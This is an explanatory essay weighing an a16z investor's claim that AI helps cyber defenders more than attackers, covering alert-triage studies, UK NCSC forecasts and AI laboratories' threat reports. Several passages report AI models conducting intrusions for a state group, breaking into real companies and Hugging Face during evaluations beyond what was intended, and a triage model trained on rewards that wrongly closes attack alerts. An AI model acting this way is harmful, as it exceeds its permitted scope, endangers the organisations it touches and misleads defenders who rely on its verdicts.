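# Joel de la Garza's argument that AI gives cyber defenders the advantage

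## Who is Joel de la Garza, and what has he claimed?

Joel de la Garza is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where he invests in computer security companies. In podcasts and short posts since 2024, he has argued that generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, favours people who defend computer networks over those who break into them. His main reason is that defenders cannot find enough people for the dull parts of the job, which AI can do. He has made the argument more in conversation than in writing, and more strongly on some occasions than on others.

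Joel de la Garza worked in cyber security before he began funding it at a16z. According to the firm's profile, *Joel de la Garza*, he ran incident response for Deutsche Bank, which means containing break-ins and finding out what the intruders reached. From 2007 to 2013 he was Citigroup's global head of threat management and cyber intelligence, and built what the profile calls the first intelligence centre of its type outside the defence industry. He then ran security at Box, a company that stores and shares files for businesses, from its time as a start-up until after it went public. He therefore speaks from experience when he says security staff are hard to hire.

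He also has a financial interest in the answer, because he invests in companies that sell AI-based defence. The profile lists Socket, Doppel, Truffle Security, Adaptive Security, Lumos and Eclypsium among those he works with closely. Socket uses language models to find risky open-source packages, as Aboukhadijeh, de la Garza and Harris discussed in *Securing the Software Supply Chain with LLMs* (2024). Doppel uses them against online impersonation, and its chief executive was de la Garza's guest on a16z's *When Deepfakes Steal $30M*. This doesn't make him wrong, but he has often made his case among people likely to agree with him. Three of the four founders who joined him on a panel to discuss handing security over to machines, in *Cybersecurity's Past, Present, and AI-Driven Future* (McPeak, Tian and colleagues, 2024), ran companies on that list.

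### Why "the red team always wins"

An organisation's cyber defenders are called the blue team. They keep software up to date, control who can log in, and watch for signs of a break-in. Within the blue team, the security operations centre (SOC) monitors the organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Its software raises warnings all day, most of them false alarms, and someone has to decide which need investigation, a task called alert triage. Much of it falls to the level-one analyst, the most junior person in the SOC, who reads logs and alerts and passes the suspicious ones to a senior colleague. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for the organisation's security.

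A red team is a group that an organisation hires to attack its own systems as a test, though de la Garza sometimes uses the phrase for attackers in general. Both kinds of attacker look for one way in. This might be a stolen password, a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists), or a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they install from someone else.

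The saying that the red team always wins is mostly a matter of arithmetic, because an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% after a hundred attempts and over 99% after five hundred. A persistent attacker can therefore win without being cleverer than the defender, provided that attempts take little effort and the defender does not learn from them.

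Three claims about generative AI's effect on this contest are easy to confuse. The first is that AI helps defenders, meaning that they do some part of their job better or more cheaply with it than without it. The second, stronger claim is that AI helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Supporting that claim requires knowing the offensive uplift, which is the extra ability AI gives an attacker, and showing that the defenders' gain is larger. The third claim, stronger still, is that defenders will end up winning. If AI on both sides halved the attacker's chance of success on each of the five hundred attempts in the earlier example, from 1% to 0.5%, the defender would have gained on balance, but the attacker would still get in about 92% of the time.

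### An optimist before ChatGPT

De la Garza thought security was improving before generative AI gave him a new reason to think so. In a conversation with Frank Chen, who headed research at a16z, he made what the firm billed as the "contrarian case" that things were getting better for people who work in security. The episode probably dates from 2018 or 2019. De la Garza was still CISO of Box in November 2017, when he, Ehrensvärd and colleagues recorded *The State of Security* (2018) at an a16z conference, and the firm introduced him in the Chen episode as "coming directly from" that job. By January 2019 he was an operating partner at a16z.

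In that episode, he granted that attackers had advanced from solo hackers working late at night, to organised networks with marketplaces and source code for sale, to nation-states. But he argued that defences had improved too, citing better hardware and software, wider awareness of the problem, cyber-insurance, public clearinghouses for information about breaches, and large improvements in the security of cloud services. The a16z summary of his reasons does not mention AI. His profile does not mention it either when explaining why he believes security is getting better; it lists easier-to-use products, the cloud, hardware devices for logging in, and unspecified "other trends".

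The early podcast shows that he had reached an optimistic conclusion for reasons other than AI, but it isn't evidence that he expected AI to favour either side. His optimism may be a consistent judgement based on watching defences improve from the inside, or he may be optimistic by temperament and find new reasons as they come along. Either way, the argument from AI has to be judged on its own merits.

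One idea from that period carries over. In *The Business of Cybercrime* (January 2019), de la Garza, Lusthaus and Winarsky discussed cybercrime as a global technology industry with many of the structures of a legitimate one. An attacker who runs a business has costs to cover, and de la Garza began with attackers' costs when he turned to generative AI.

### Ten thousand interns

In May 2024 a16z released three podcasts with him in just over a week. His guest on the 3 May episode was Feross Aboukhadijeh, the founder of Socket. De la Garza said that many attackers work under limits of cost and resources "that a lot of the blue teams don't have". He then recalled the adage about the red team and doubted it because of the potential of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a code runner or a browser. If developers can build agents as good as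 an intern, or perhaps a level-one analyst, and a defender could deploy 10,000 of them with unlimited time, he said, things would improve. He saw a path for things "to get markedly better", even though adversaries have the same tools.

The agents in this picture are not very good individually, but their numbers make up for it. Earlier in the episode, Aboukhadijeh had given an example of work that suits them. He said Socket finds hundreds of malicious packages a week, and many are crude. Someone adds five lines to the end of a file, and those lines send the victim's secret settings to the attacker. Anyone who looked at the code would notice, but nobody at any company had. He did not think a language model reads code as well as a human does, but nobody can pay humans to read all the open-source code in the world, and a model can narrow it down to an amount that humans can manage. A large number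 of weak agents would catch many of these crude attacks. It is much less clear that they would catch patient, state-backed attacks, which Aboukhadijeh himself distinguished from everyday ones.

The premise is odd because Aboukhadijeh and colleagues presented the episode as being partly about "understaffed security teams", and an understaffed team has a resource constraint. De la Garza most likely meant money. A large bank can pay for far more analysts than it can find, so if software can do an analyst's work, the bank can buy more of it, while a criminal has to limit spending. This reasoning works for the bank, but not for a volunteer who maintains an open-source package alone, or against a government with a hacking budget.

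De la Garza clearly says that AI could help defenders. In his remark about adversaries, he comes closer to comparing the two sides, because he expects things to improve after both have the tools and gives attackers' costs as a reason. But the agents have to reach a certain standard, someone has to deploy them in huge numbers, and he describes the result as "a path". He said that things would get better, not that the red team would stop winning. The bolder phrase attached to the episode, that language models "could be a turning point" for blue teams, comes from a16z's introduction, which presents the views of host and guest together.

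Three days later, in *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), de la Garza joined the security chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss how language models change both offence and defence. On 10 May, *How to Think About Foundation Models for Cybersecurity* (Lackey, de la Garza and Harris, 2024) covered the tedious work that AI might take over from defenders. Zane Lackey, a general partner at a16z, called it "very much an open question" how much the models would help. De la Garza said that earlier machine learning had done poorly in security, largely because companies will not share the data needed to train it. A large organisation might have 20,000 incidents a year, he said, and perhaps half would make an embarrassing newspaper story.

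He was more optimistic later in the same conversation, when he cited the dispute between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich over whether innovation outruns scarcity, and said he was happy to bet on innovation. He was talking about a scarcity of the computing infrastructure that runs AI models, and he hoped openly released models would help people find ways around it. This was not a bet on defenders, since attackers can use those models too.

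### December 2025

The plainest version of his claim is in a16z's *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, from 10 December 2025. The guest was Matt Knight, who had been OpenAI's CISO for five years and now led Aardvark, an AI agent that looks for flaws in software and writes patches for them. Aardvark had found a memory-corruption bug in OpenSSH, a program that administrators worldwide use to log in to remote machines and that experts had been checking for decades.

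De la Garza saw this as meeting a test he had set about two years earlier, when he said AI for security would be starting to work once it found new zero-days in heavily audited code. He now treated AI's help to defenders as something he could observe, but he said AI seemed to be having an effect first in code security, because a machine can check the answers there. Many of the other security problems that people had tried to hand to AI lack that property, he said. Alert triage looks like one of them, because no test can settle whether an odd login at 3 a.m. was innocent as clearly as a program can confirm that a bug crashes a server. His best evidence that AI helps defenders therefore comes from code security, while his labour argument is mostly about a different part of the job.

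He then asked Knight whether the models suit attackers or defenders better. He argued that an attacker has unlimited attempts and needs only one to succeed, so a tireless machine should suit attackers, at least those with unlimited money. Knight answered that defenders get unlimited attempts too. The reply, in the fuller transcript of *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, was "Well, now you do." De la Garza added that defenders have to be right every time, while attackers can fail 99% of the time. Knight called this debatable, and the conversation turned to intruders who gain some access but soon lose it. Such cases are a fair objection to the old saying that defenders must always be right, because it counts an intruder's first access as a defeat.

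Knight, not de la Garza, said outright that defenders are ahead. He thought the value of AI was accruing "far in their favor" and that most CISOs would agree. De la Garza supplied a reason, saying that "the value for these tools will more readily accrue to the blue team", the defenders, because that is where the labour shortage is greatest. He said that advertising for a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, brings hundreds of applicants, while advertising for a really good blue team engineer turns up about three.

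Neither transcript labels its speakers, so attributing that sentence to de la Garza is an inference, but a strong one. The episode notes from a16z name two participants, and the remark comes straight after Knight's opinion about where the value is going and refers back to the other man's point. It also matches the argument about scarce labour that de la Garza signed in *Big Ideas 2026*, under the heading "AI revives cybersecurity hiring".

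Here he says that AI helps defenders more than attackers, but he says it in passing, qualifies it with "I think", and bases it on his experience as an employer. That experience supports less than he takes from it. Penetration testers work for the organisations they attack, so receiving many applications from them shows that offensive work is popular among people looking for honest jobs. It is weak evidence about whether criminal gangs or intelligence services are short of staff, and he would need to compare those attackers' gains from AI with defenders' gains.

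The suggestion that defenders "might finally be gaining the upper hand" comes from a16z's introduction, and de la Garza did not say that defenders will end up winning. Moments after the remark about the blue team, the conversation returned to the idea that the red team always wins and that defence is the hard side. Some reasons for doubt appear in posts he co-wrote in September 2025 and April 2026, and in August 2026 podcasts on what a16z described as models "increasingly capable of hacking". In December 2025 he expressed a more modest hope. He had seen a figure of 3.5 million unfilled security jobs, which he was sure was inflated, and he thought 2026 might be the year when security teams began to get more done with the people they had.

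## How would automating routine security work help defenders?

De la Garza's fullest written account of the labour argument is his two-paragraph post of 9 December 2025, "AI revives cybersecurity hiring". He blames the staff shortage largely on what security teams buy.

### The detect-everything cycle

According to de la Garza, security teams buy products that detect everything, then have to review all the results. That means reading logs, which he calls "soul-crushing" level-one work. Companies try to hire highly skilled technicians to do it, but nobody wants the jobs, so they stay empty. He calls this "false labor scarcity" because the teams' own purchases created the work. He says automation could easily handle half of a large security team's work, but the staff are too overloaded to work out which half. AI tools would work that out for them, and they could go back to chasing attackers,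 building systems and fixing flaws.

Some of this matches what security staff report. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, a yearly survey by the training organisation SANS, found that 42% of SOCs put all their incoming data into a SIEM, the central system that collects logs and raises alerts. Many had no plan for managing it. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked 444 security staff what works best to keep people in a SOC. Meaningful work came first with 26% and money came fourth with 14%, which fits de la Garza's claim that drudgery drives people away.

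But if the scarcity is false in his sense, AI isn't the only solution. A team could also buy fewer detectors or tune them better. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the network of a very large technology company and attacked it in 26 ways. Simple rules that matched single events against known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A system with no language model, which added up weak signals about the same person or machine and gave less weight to rules that fire constantly, found 63% with 11 false alarms a day. De la Garza may therefore be right about what causes the drudgery but give generative AI too much credit as the solution.

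### Three thousand alerts a day

A machine can improve triage without judging alerts better than a person does. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a security operations center (SOC) receives 3,000 alerts a day, of which 3 are real attacks. Its staff have time to review only half the alerts, which they pick at random. Even if they never make a mistake, they miss an average of 1.5 attacks a day, because they never open the other half. An AI system that reviews all 3,000 alerts but overlooks 5% of the attacks would miss an average of 0.15 a day, a tenth as many, despite being less accurate on the alerts it reviews. It would miss fewer attacks than the staff at any miss rate below 50%, which is the logic behind de la Garza's 10,000 tireless interns.

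The AI also has to dismiss most of the harmless alerts. If it passed on a quarter of them, people would have about 750 a day to check, which they could manage. If it passed on more than half, people would have more than the 1,500 they have time to check, and some alerts about real attacks would again go unread.

Attackers who learn what the AI overlooks are a harder problem, because they can choose attacks that fall in the 5% it misses. Random review is difficult to exploit, since an attacker who repeats a trick five times, setting off one alert each time, has only a 3% chance that nobody reads any of the alerts. But a trick that reliably fools the AI works all five times. If a share s of attacks uses such a trick, the AI misses 3 × (s + 0.05(1 − s)) attacks a day, which reaches 1.5 when s is about 47%. The advantage therefore remains if a fair number of attackers adapt, but disappears if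 most do. Having people read a random sample of the alerts that the AI dismisses would restore some of the protection.

It is hard to say how many SOCs look like this one. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a SANS paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, writes that enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of teams can't keep pace, and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. SANS's summary attributes the last two figures to its 2025 survey, but neither appears in Crowley's report of that survey. A survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security put the uninvestigated share at 28%, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), while Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports 63% from Vectra AI's survey of 1,450. Prophet Security and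 Vectra AI both sell products to overloaded teams. Half is only a reasonable guess at the true share.

The number of alerts matters even more. SANS calculates that 4,500 alerts a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks. By the same arithmetic, 3,000 would occupy about 63. SOCs in Crowley's 2025 survey most commonly had two to ten people, and ten people could read fewer than 500 alerts a day. However, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), Prophet's own account of its survey, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day, which would take about two analysts. The example therefore suits a large bank, the kind of place where de la Garza used to work, much better than the median organisation.

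### Language models on the alert queue

In a16z's December 2025 podcast, Matt Knight of OpenAI described an early test of using AI to review security logs. GPT-3 had been useless for this when he joined the company in 2020. In the summer of 2022, his team gave a half-trained version of GPT-4 some records of commands typed on company machines and asked it to judge, as an expert analyst would, whether a human should review them. The model didn't flag a user setting up a web server, but it recommended a review when the team altered the records so that the user accessed secrets or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the machine. De la Garza remarked that companies hire people with ten years' experience of taking malware apart at the NSA and then have them read such logs. Knight gave no error rate, so his account shows that the model could do the task but not how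 reliably.

Trials in which people work alongside a model have found large gains, though the seller often ran the trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's own agent for sorting suspicious emails that staff had reported. Analysts who had the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Reassuringly, they did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny, although wrongly accepting a "harmless" verdict is the more dangerous mistake.

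*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the research, lists an earlier trial of a Microsoft assistant in which 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate. It also describes how 45 analysts at one organisation used GPT-4 over ten months. They sent it 3,090 queries, or about seven per analyst per month, most often to find out what a command did (31%) or to write and edit text (22%). Only some of the analysts kept using it, and the analysts still handled the alert queue themselves.

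*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports similar results from a simulated SOC, where an assistant called CyberAlly cut false positives from 70% to 35% and investigation time from three hours to one. In digital forensics, the work of reconstructing what an intruder did, the review lists case studies from 2024 in which reporting took 58% less time. But this June, SANS's *From Alert to Evidence* (2026) described the usefulness of language models in forensics and triage as "still uncertain".

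De la Garza's argument depends on software that can safely close alerts by itself, because a SOC that can't open half its alerts needs more than an assistant. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) came close to doing this, catching 97.1% of 475 attacks and correctly rejecting 73.4% of 319 false alarms. *SIR-Bench* reports that analysts under time pressure typically catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but these figures come from general operational data, not from analysts working through the same cases.

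Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, got much worse results at first. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, one alert at a time and made it search the logs for evidence. Of 1,247 alerts, 225 came from attacks. The best of five common methods missed 40.4% of these, and the worst missed 70.2%. Much of the trouble came from searches that found nothing. After such searches, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, as though the lack of evidence showed that the alerts were harmless. Asking the model to check its own work did not help either. In one method, this corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

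The researchers then built a system in which one agent commits to a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. Using the same model, it missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, barely more than the 18% that came from attacks. This was a large improvement, but the researchers had designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts. The test was also narrow, because two kinds of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A rule that passed on every alert of those two kinds would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms.

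Canale's simulation put language models at the end of the detection system, where they received only the alerts that earlier stages had let through. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, but they also removed 31–44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected.

Applying these error rates to the imaginary SOC gives a sense of scale. The tests used different alerts, so the table can't be used to rank the systems.

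| Who reviews the alerts | Attacks missed | Missed per day, out of 3 | False alarms left for people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, a random half, no errors | 50% | 1.5 | about 1,500 |
| *SIR-Bench* agent | 2.9% | 0.09 | about 800 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, best common method | 40.4% | 1.2 | about 3 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, redesigned system | 3.1% | 0.09 | about 35 |
| Canale, models without fixed rules | 31–44% | 0.9–1.3 | 250–300 |

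An off-the-shelf model would improve only modestly on people who ignore half their alerts, and the worst of the five common methods would do worse than those people, missing 2.1 attacks a day. Careful designs do far better. Canale got good results by using fixed rules to send the riskiest alerts straight to people and letting the model close other alerts only when it was highly confident. With this design, Google's Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day over three simulated runs without losing any of the 127 detected attacks, though it lost four in three further runs. In the first three runs, 80% of the detected attacks reached people whatever the model decided, so most of the safety came from the fixed rules. As the example suggests, attackers who adapted to a model's verdicts could get more past it.

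### Secret data and answers nobody can check

De la Garza himself has named companies' refusal to share security data for training as an obstacle. *Navigating the Impact of Generative AI on Enterprise Security* (2024), an a16z editorial based on his and Zane Lackey's views, added a second obstacle, that security data has no standard format. It predicted that AI would be more useful for reviewing code and for investigating incidents after they happen.

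Secrecy has limited training less than it seemed it would. Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned system worked with a general-purpose model that had no special training for the task, and did almost as well with a small, openly available one. Secrecy now makes testing harder instead. Canale had to simulate a large provider's records because outsiders can't study the real ones. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection systems found the red team's activity only once while staying within ten false alarms a day.

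The other obstacle, that much security work has no machine-checkable answers, is harder to get around. A SOC that wrongly closes an alert may not find out until the intruder does damage, if it finds out at all. In a simulation the researcher knows every right answer, so Canale could train a small model by rewarding correct verdicts. When tested on kinds of attack that were not in its training, the model wrongly closed 43–86% of attack alerts across six training runs, up from 36% before training. Canale tentatively suggests that the scoring favored closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. It seems that rewarding correct verdicts can lead a model to close too many alerts even when every right answer is known.

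### How many jobs are empty, and why?

De la Garza's post says that unfilled security jobs grew from under 1 million in 2013 to 3 million in 2021, but it doesn't name a source or a country. In the next day's podcast, he doubted a figure of 3.5 million unfilled jobs, which was supposedly for the US alone. a16z's episode notes repeat that number without the country.

The US is very unlikely to have 3.5 million security vacancies. ASIS's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets*, which reports a survey by the certification body ISC2, puts the global security workforce at 5.5 million in 2024. SANS puts the global shortfall at 4.8 million, so 3.5 million US vacancies would be nearly three-quarters of it. The 3.5 million is much more likely to be a global figure. The shortfall is also an estimate of how many more people organisations need, which can be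 far more than the number they are trying to hire.

Employers often aren't trying to fill these jobs, because they don have the money. In ISC2's 2024 survey, 39% of respondents blamed staff shortages on a lack of budget, which replaced the usual top reason, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The workforce grew by only 0.1% that year, after 8.7% the year before. In 2025, 30% blamed a lack of talent and 29% a lack of budget, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge*. ISC2 (2025) also found that 33% of respondents worked for organisations that lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately. The tedium of reading logs can therefore only partly explain the vacancies.

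Tight budgets strengthen de la Garza's case that automation would help security teams, but weaken his case that it would revive hiring. Software that costs less than an analyst is valuable to a team that can't afford analysts, and in Canale's simulation the calls to Gemini 4 cost about $2 for two days. But a company with a hiring freeze has little reason to lift it once software is doing the work, so AI might close the staffing gap by eliminating the vacancies.

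His comparison of job applicants concerns a different shortage, that of skilled engineers. The three or so applicants he could find for a blue team job are really good engineers, and automating log review does not create more of them. It does free up the time of those who are stuck reading logs, like the NSA veteran in his example. But where junior staff read the logs, automation may remove the job in which they would have learned the trade. ISC2 was already worried about "a concerning shortage of entry points for new talent", as ASIS reports. Knight gave a partial answer in the podcast when he said he thought AI would make it much easier for newcomers to teach themselves difficult subjects, as he once had to do with wireless systems.

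### The forecast for 2026

The post predicted that AI would "break this cycle and close this hiring gap" in 2026, but by June it had done neither. Crowley's 2026 survey found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's work. Respondents still cited a lack of skilled staff more often than any other challenge. Security chiefs, whom Crowley surveyed separately, complained of headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced people. Crowley expects demand for generalist analysts who are good with AI, but writes that this shift is "not yet reflected in current hiring data".

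Prophet's survey, published in August, is more favourable to the technology. Kohgadai reports that 40% of respondents were running AI in their SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Of the teams running it, 72% said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. However, 46% of the teams that had built their own tools had scrapped or replaced them. The favourable results also concern time saved, which need not reduce the number of vacancies.

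When de la Garza asked Knight whether AI was beginning to replace level-one analysts or was still only augmenting them, Knight saw "no line of sight" to any effect on jobs. He said security teams needed tools to augment the people they had "because we just don't have enough people".

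## What do governments and AI laboratories say about AI's help to attackers?

Governments and AI laboratories agree that AI already helps attackers and expect it to help them more over the next two years. They say less about whether attackers gain more than defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, has addressed that question directly but given mixed answers. In September 2026 one of its senior officials argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. Six weeks later, the NCSC predicted in its annual review that defenders would keep the advantage.

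### Britain's newest tests and warnings

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks by having them attack practice networks called ranges. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models have solved the hardest range AISI has built, although AISI had planted no flaw in it. One model broke in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. On 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

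An attacker that breaks in on every run needs only one attempt, not hundreds. Defenders could run the same models on their own networks first, though, and a test that measures only attacks can't show which side would benefit more.

On 24 November, the NCSC also reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers were running agent software designed for red teams on cheap open models, or on models they paid illegal resellers to access. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and it cost little. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using one of these tools.

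Such tools weaken the part of de la Garza's 2024 argument that relied on attackers having tighter budgets than many defenders. Other details are more favorable to his argument. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of what it saw, and that the tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. Many mediocre AI analysts could be very useful against noisy attacks, because a SOC that leaves half its alerts unread can miss even an obvious attack.

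Martin gives no figure for the rise. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws but said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements could be true if attackers are switching to AI from older methods, because AI-assisted attacks could then rise while the total stays the same.

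The annual review, published on 3 November, says most successful attacks during the year still relied on familiar methods. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote service. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale.

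### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The NCSC uses fixed terms to express how likely its forecasts are, and each term stands for a range of probabilities on a scale that British intelligence analysts share. The table gives its main judgements to 2027, from its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), and two later ones about 2028. The first 2028 judgement comes from a June 2026 speech, which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes, and the second comes from the annual review.

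| What the NCSC forecast | By | Its term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and many that don't | 2027 | almost certain | 95% or more |
| More states and other groups gain access to AI tools for breaking in | 2027 | highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | 2027 | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
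| Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | 2027 | unlikely | 25–35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for defence | 2027 | remote chance | 5% or less |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | 2028 | likely | 55–75% |
| A ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure uses AI-powered malware | 2028 | highly likely | 80–90% |

The forecast about full automation now looks too cautious, given AISI's results. fromIT reports that the NCSC considers any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. By that standard, the NCSC's own 2025 assessment is probably out of date too. The agency has since published a new one, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers the period to 2028.

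The NCSC expected AI to help software developers and system owners with defence, but it saw almost no chance that this help would reach everyone by 2027. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already fallen to days, and the NCSC expected it to shrink further. Organisations that are slow to update their software would suffer most.

In June 2026, American cyber security agencies joined their Five Eyes counterparts in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand in a similar warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The agencies wrote that AI would improve defence "over time" and expected it to transform both attack and defence within months. The statement calls on executives to act and gives no probabilities, so it is weaker evidence than the NCSC's assessment.

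### What the laboratories have seen

Anthropic has described the best-known case of a government using its Claude model to attack. On The CyberWire's *Is the next frontier model your biggest threat or your best defender?* (2026), Rob Bair, who heads the company's national security partnerships, said a Chinese state group used Claude to break into public and private organisations, some with mature security. He called the operation "fully autonomous", which is an overstatement. Anthropic estimated in its November 2025 report on the campaign that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people still made a few key decisions.

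Bair also described criminals who sell working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, even though they can't code and don't understand how their own software works. When it breaks, they ask AI how to fix it. AI is clearly helping these attackers by supplying skilled labour they lack. This is a difficulty for de la Garza, who expects defenders to gain more from AI because their labour shortage is worse.

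OpenAI also publishes threat reports. Alex Stamos, a security expert who teaches at Stanford, described both companies' reports on KQED's *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026). He said they showed advanced attackers automating several stages of an attack, including breaking in, exploring a network and setting up channels to control it. Tasks that once needed human effort were becoming faster and cheaper, he said.

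These reports are good evidence that misuse happens but a poor guide to how common it is, because a laboratory sees only what people do with its own services. Stamos pointed out that attackers who use a hosted model leave records that the police can obtain, but the laboratory has nothing to report if they run an open model locally. In April he thought open models were six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, has since said it is "no longer safe" to assume that attackers will lag by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

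Models have also broken into real systems when nobody meant them to. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test.

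These break-ins are weak evidence of how much AI helps criminals, since no criminal was directing the models. They are relevant to de la Garza's picture of a defender with 10,000 AI interns, because a company that gives thousands of agents access to its own network has to be able to control them.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Stamos said Anthropic's earlier models had found dozens or hundreds of flaws, while Mythos had found thousands. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in open-source software that people thought was secure. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, said on ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that the model had also carried out a simulated network break-in that would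 have taken a person ten hours.

Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 40 companies, including some of its competitors, and to important open-source projects, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also promised to report within 90 days on which flaws had been fixed.

Mythos passes de la Garza's test of finding new zero-days in heavily audited code many times over, but the test can't show whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, because both start by finding the flaw. Buchanan thought that releasing Mythos to everyone "would clearly benefit the offense". On that view, defenders' early gains came from Anthropic's decision about who could use the model first. Such a lead is temporary. According to iTnews, the Australian agency said researchers had reproduced many of the Mythos discoveries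 with cheap open models. However, a flaw can be easier to find once someone has shown where it is.

The laboratories and their advisers are more hopeful about the long run. Buchanan said Anthropic wanted to give defenders the advantage. He and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, described a future in which AI has found most existing software flaws, the software's owners have fixed them, and new code is secure from the start. Sulmeyer doubted that society would manage it. Some companies that wrote vulnerable software no longer exist, and the operators of critical infrastructure can't easily shut it down for updates.

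Anthropic and OpenAI also sell to defenders. On a podcast hosted by Anthropic's business partner TrendAI, Bair said that building AI into defence was "the only way" to stop future criminals and states. He also promoted Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code for flaws. Matt Knight, who told de la Garza that defenders were ahead, leads a similar product at OpenAI. A laboratory can profit both from warning about AI attacks and from promoting AI defence, because the warning gives customers a reason to buy the defence. A laboratory's specific findings, such as a flaw that others can check, deserve more trust than its forecasts about who will benefit from AI.

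### Anne Neuberger's condition

Anne Neuberger conditionally agrees with de la Garza's conclusion. She was deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology in the Biden White House and is now a senior adviser to a16z. In a16z's *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, she said that AI helps defence more than attack because defence is harder and still involves far more manual work. Like de la Garza, she thinks AI helps most where people are overstretched.

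Neuberger said that AI could change defence for the better "if we can get our act together quickly", and that defenders who don't use it are now much worse off because a person can't keep up with a machine. She wanted chief executives to tell their security teams that doing nothing is riskier than deploying immature tools, and to support those teams when something goes wrong. She also wanted companies to share what they learn, which she said health privacy and data protection rules sometimes prevent.

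Neuberger's most concrete proposal concerned accounts with unusual activity. Monitoring systems used to alert an administrator, who would find out whether the employee was just working on something new. She thinks attacks now move too fast for that, so software should switch off the account first and people should investigate afterwards. Companies would have to accept more false alarms that interrupt legitimate work.

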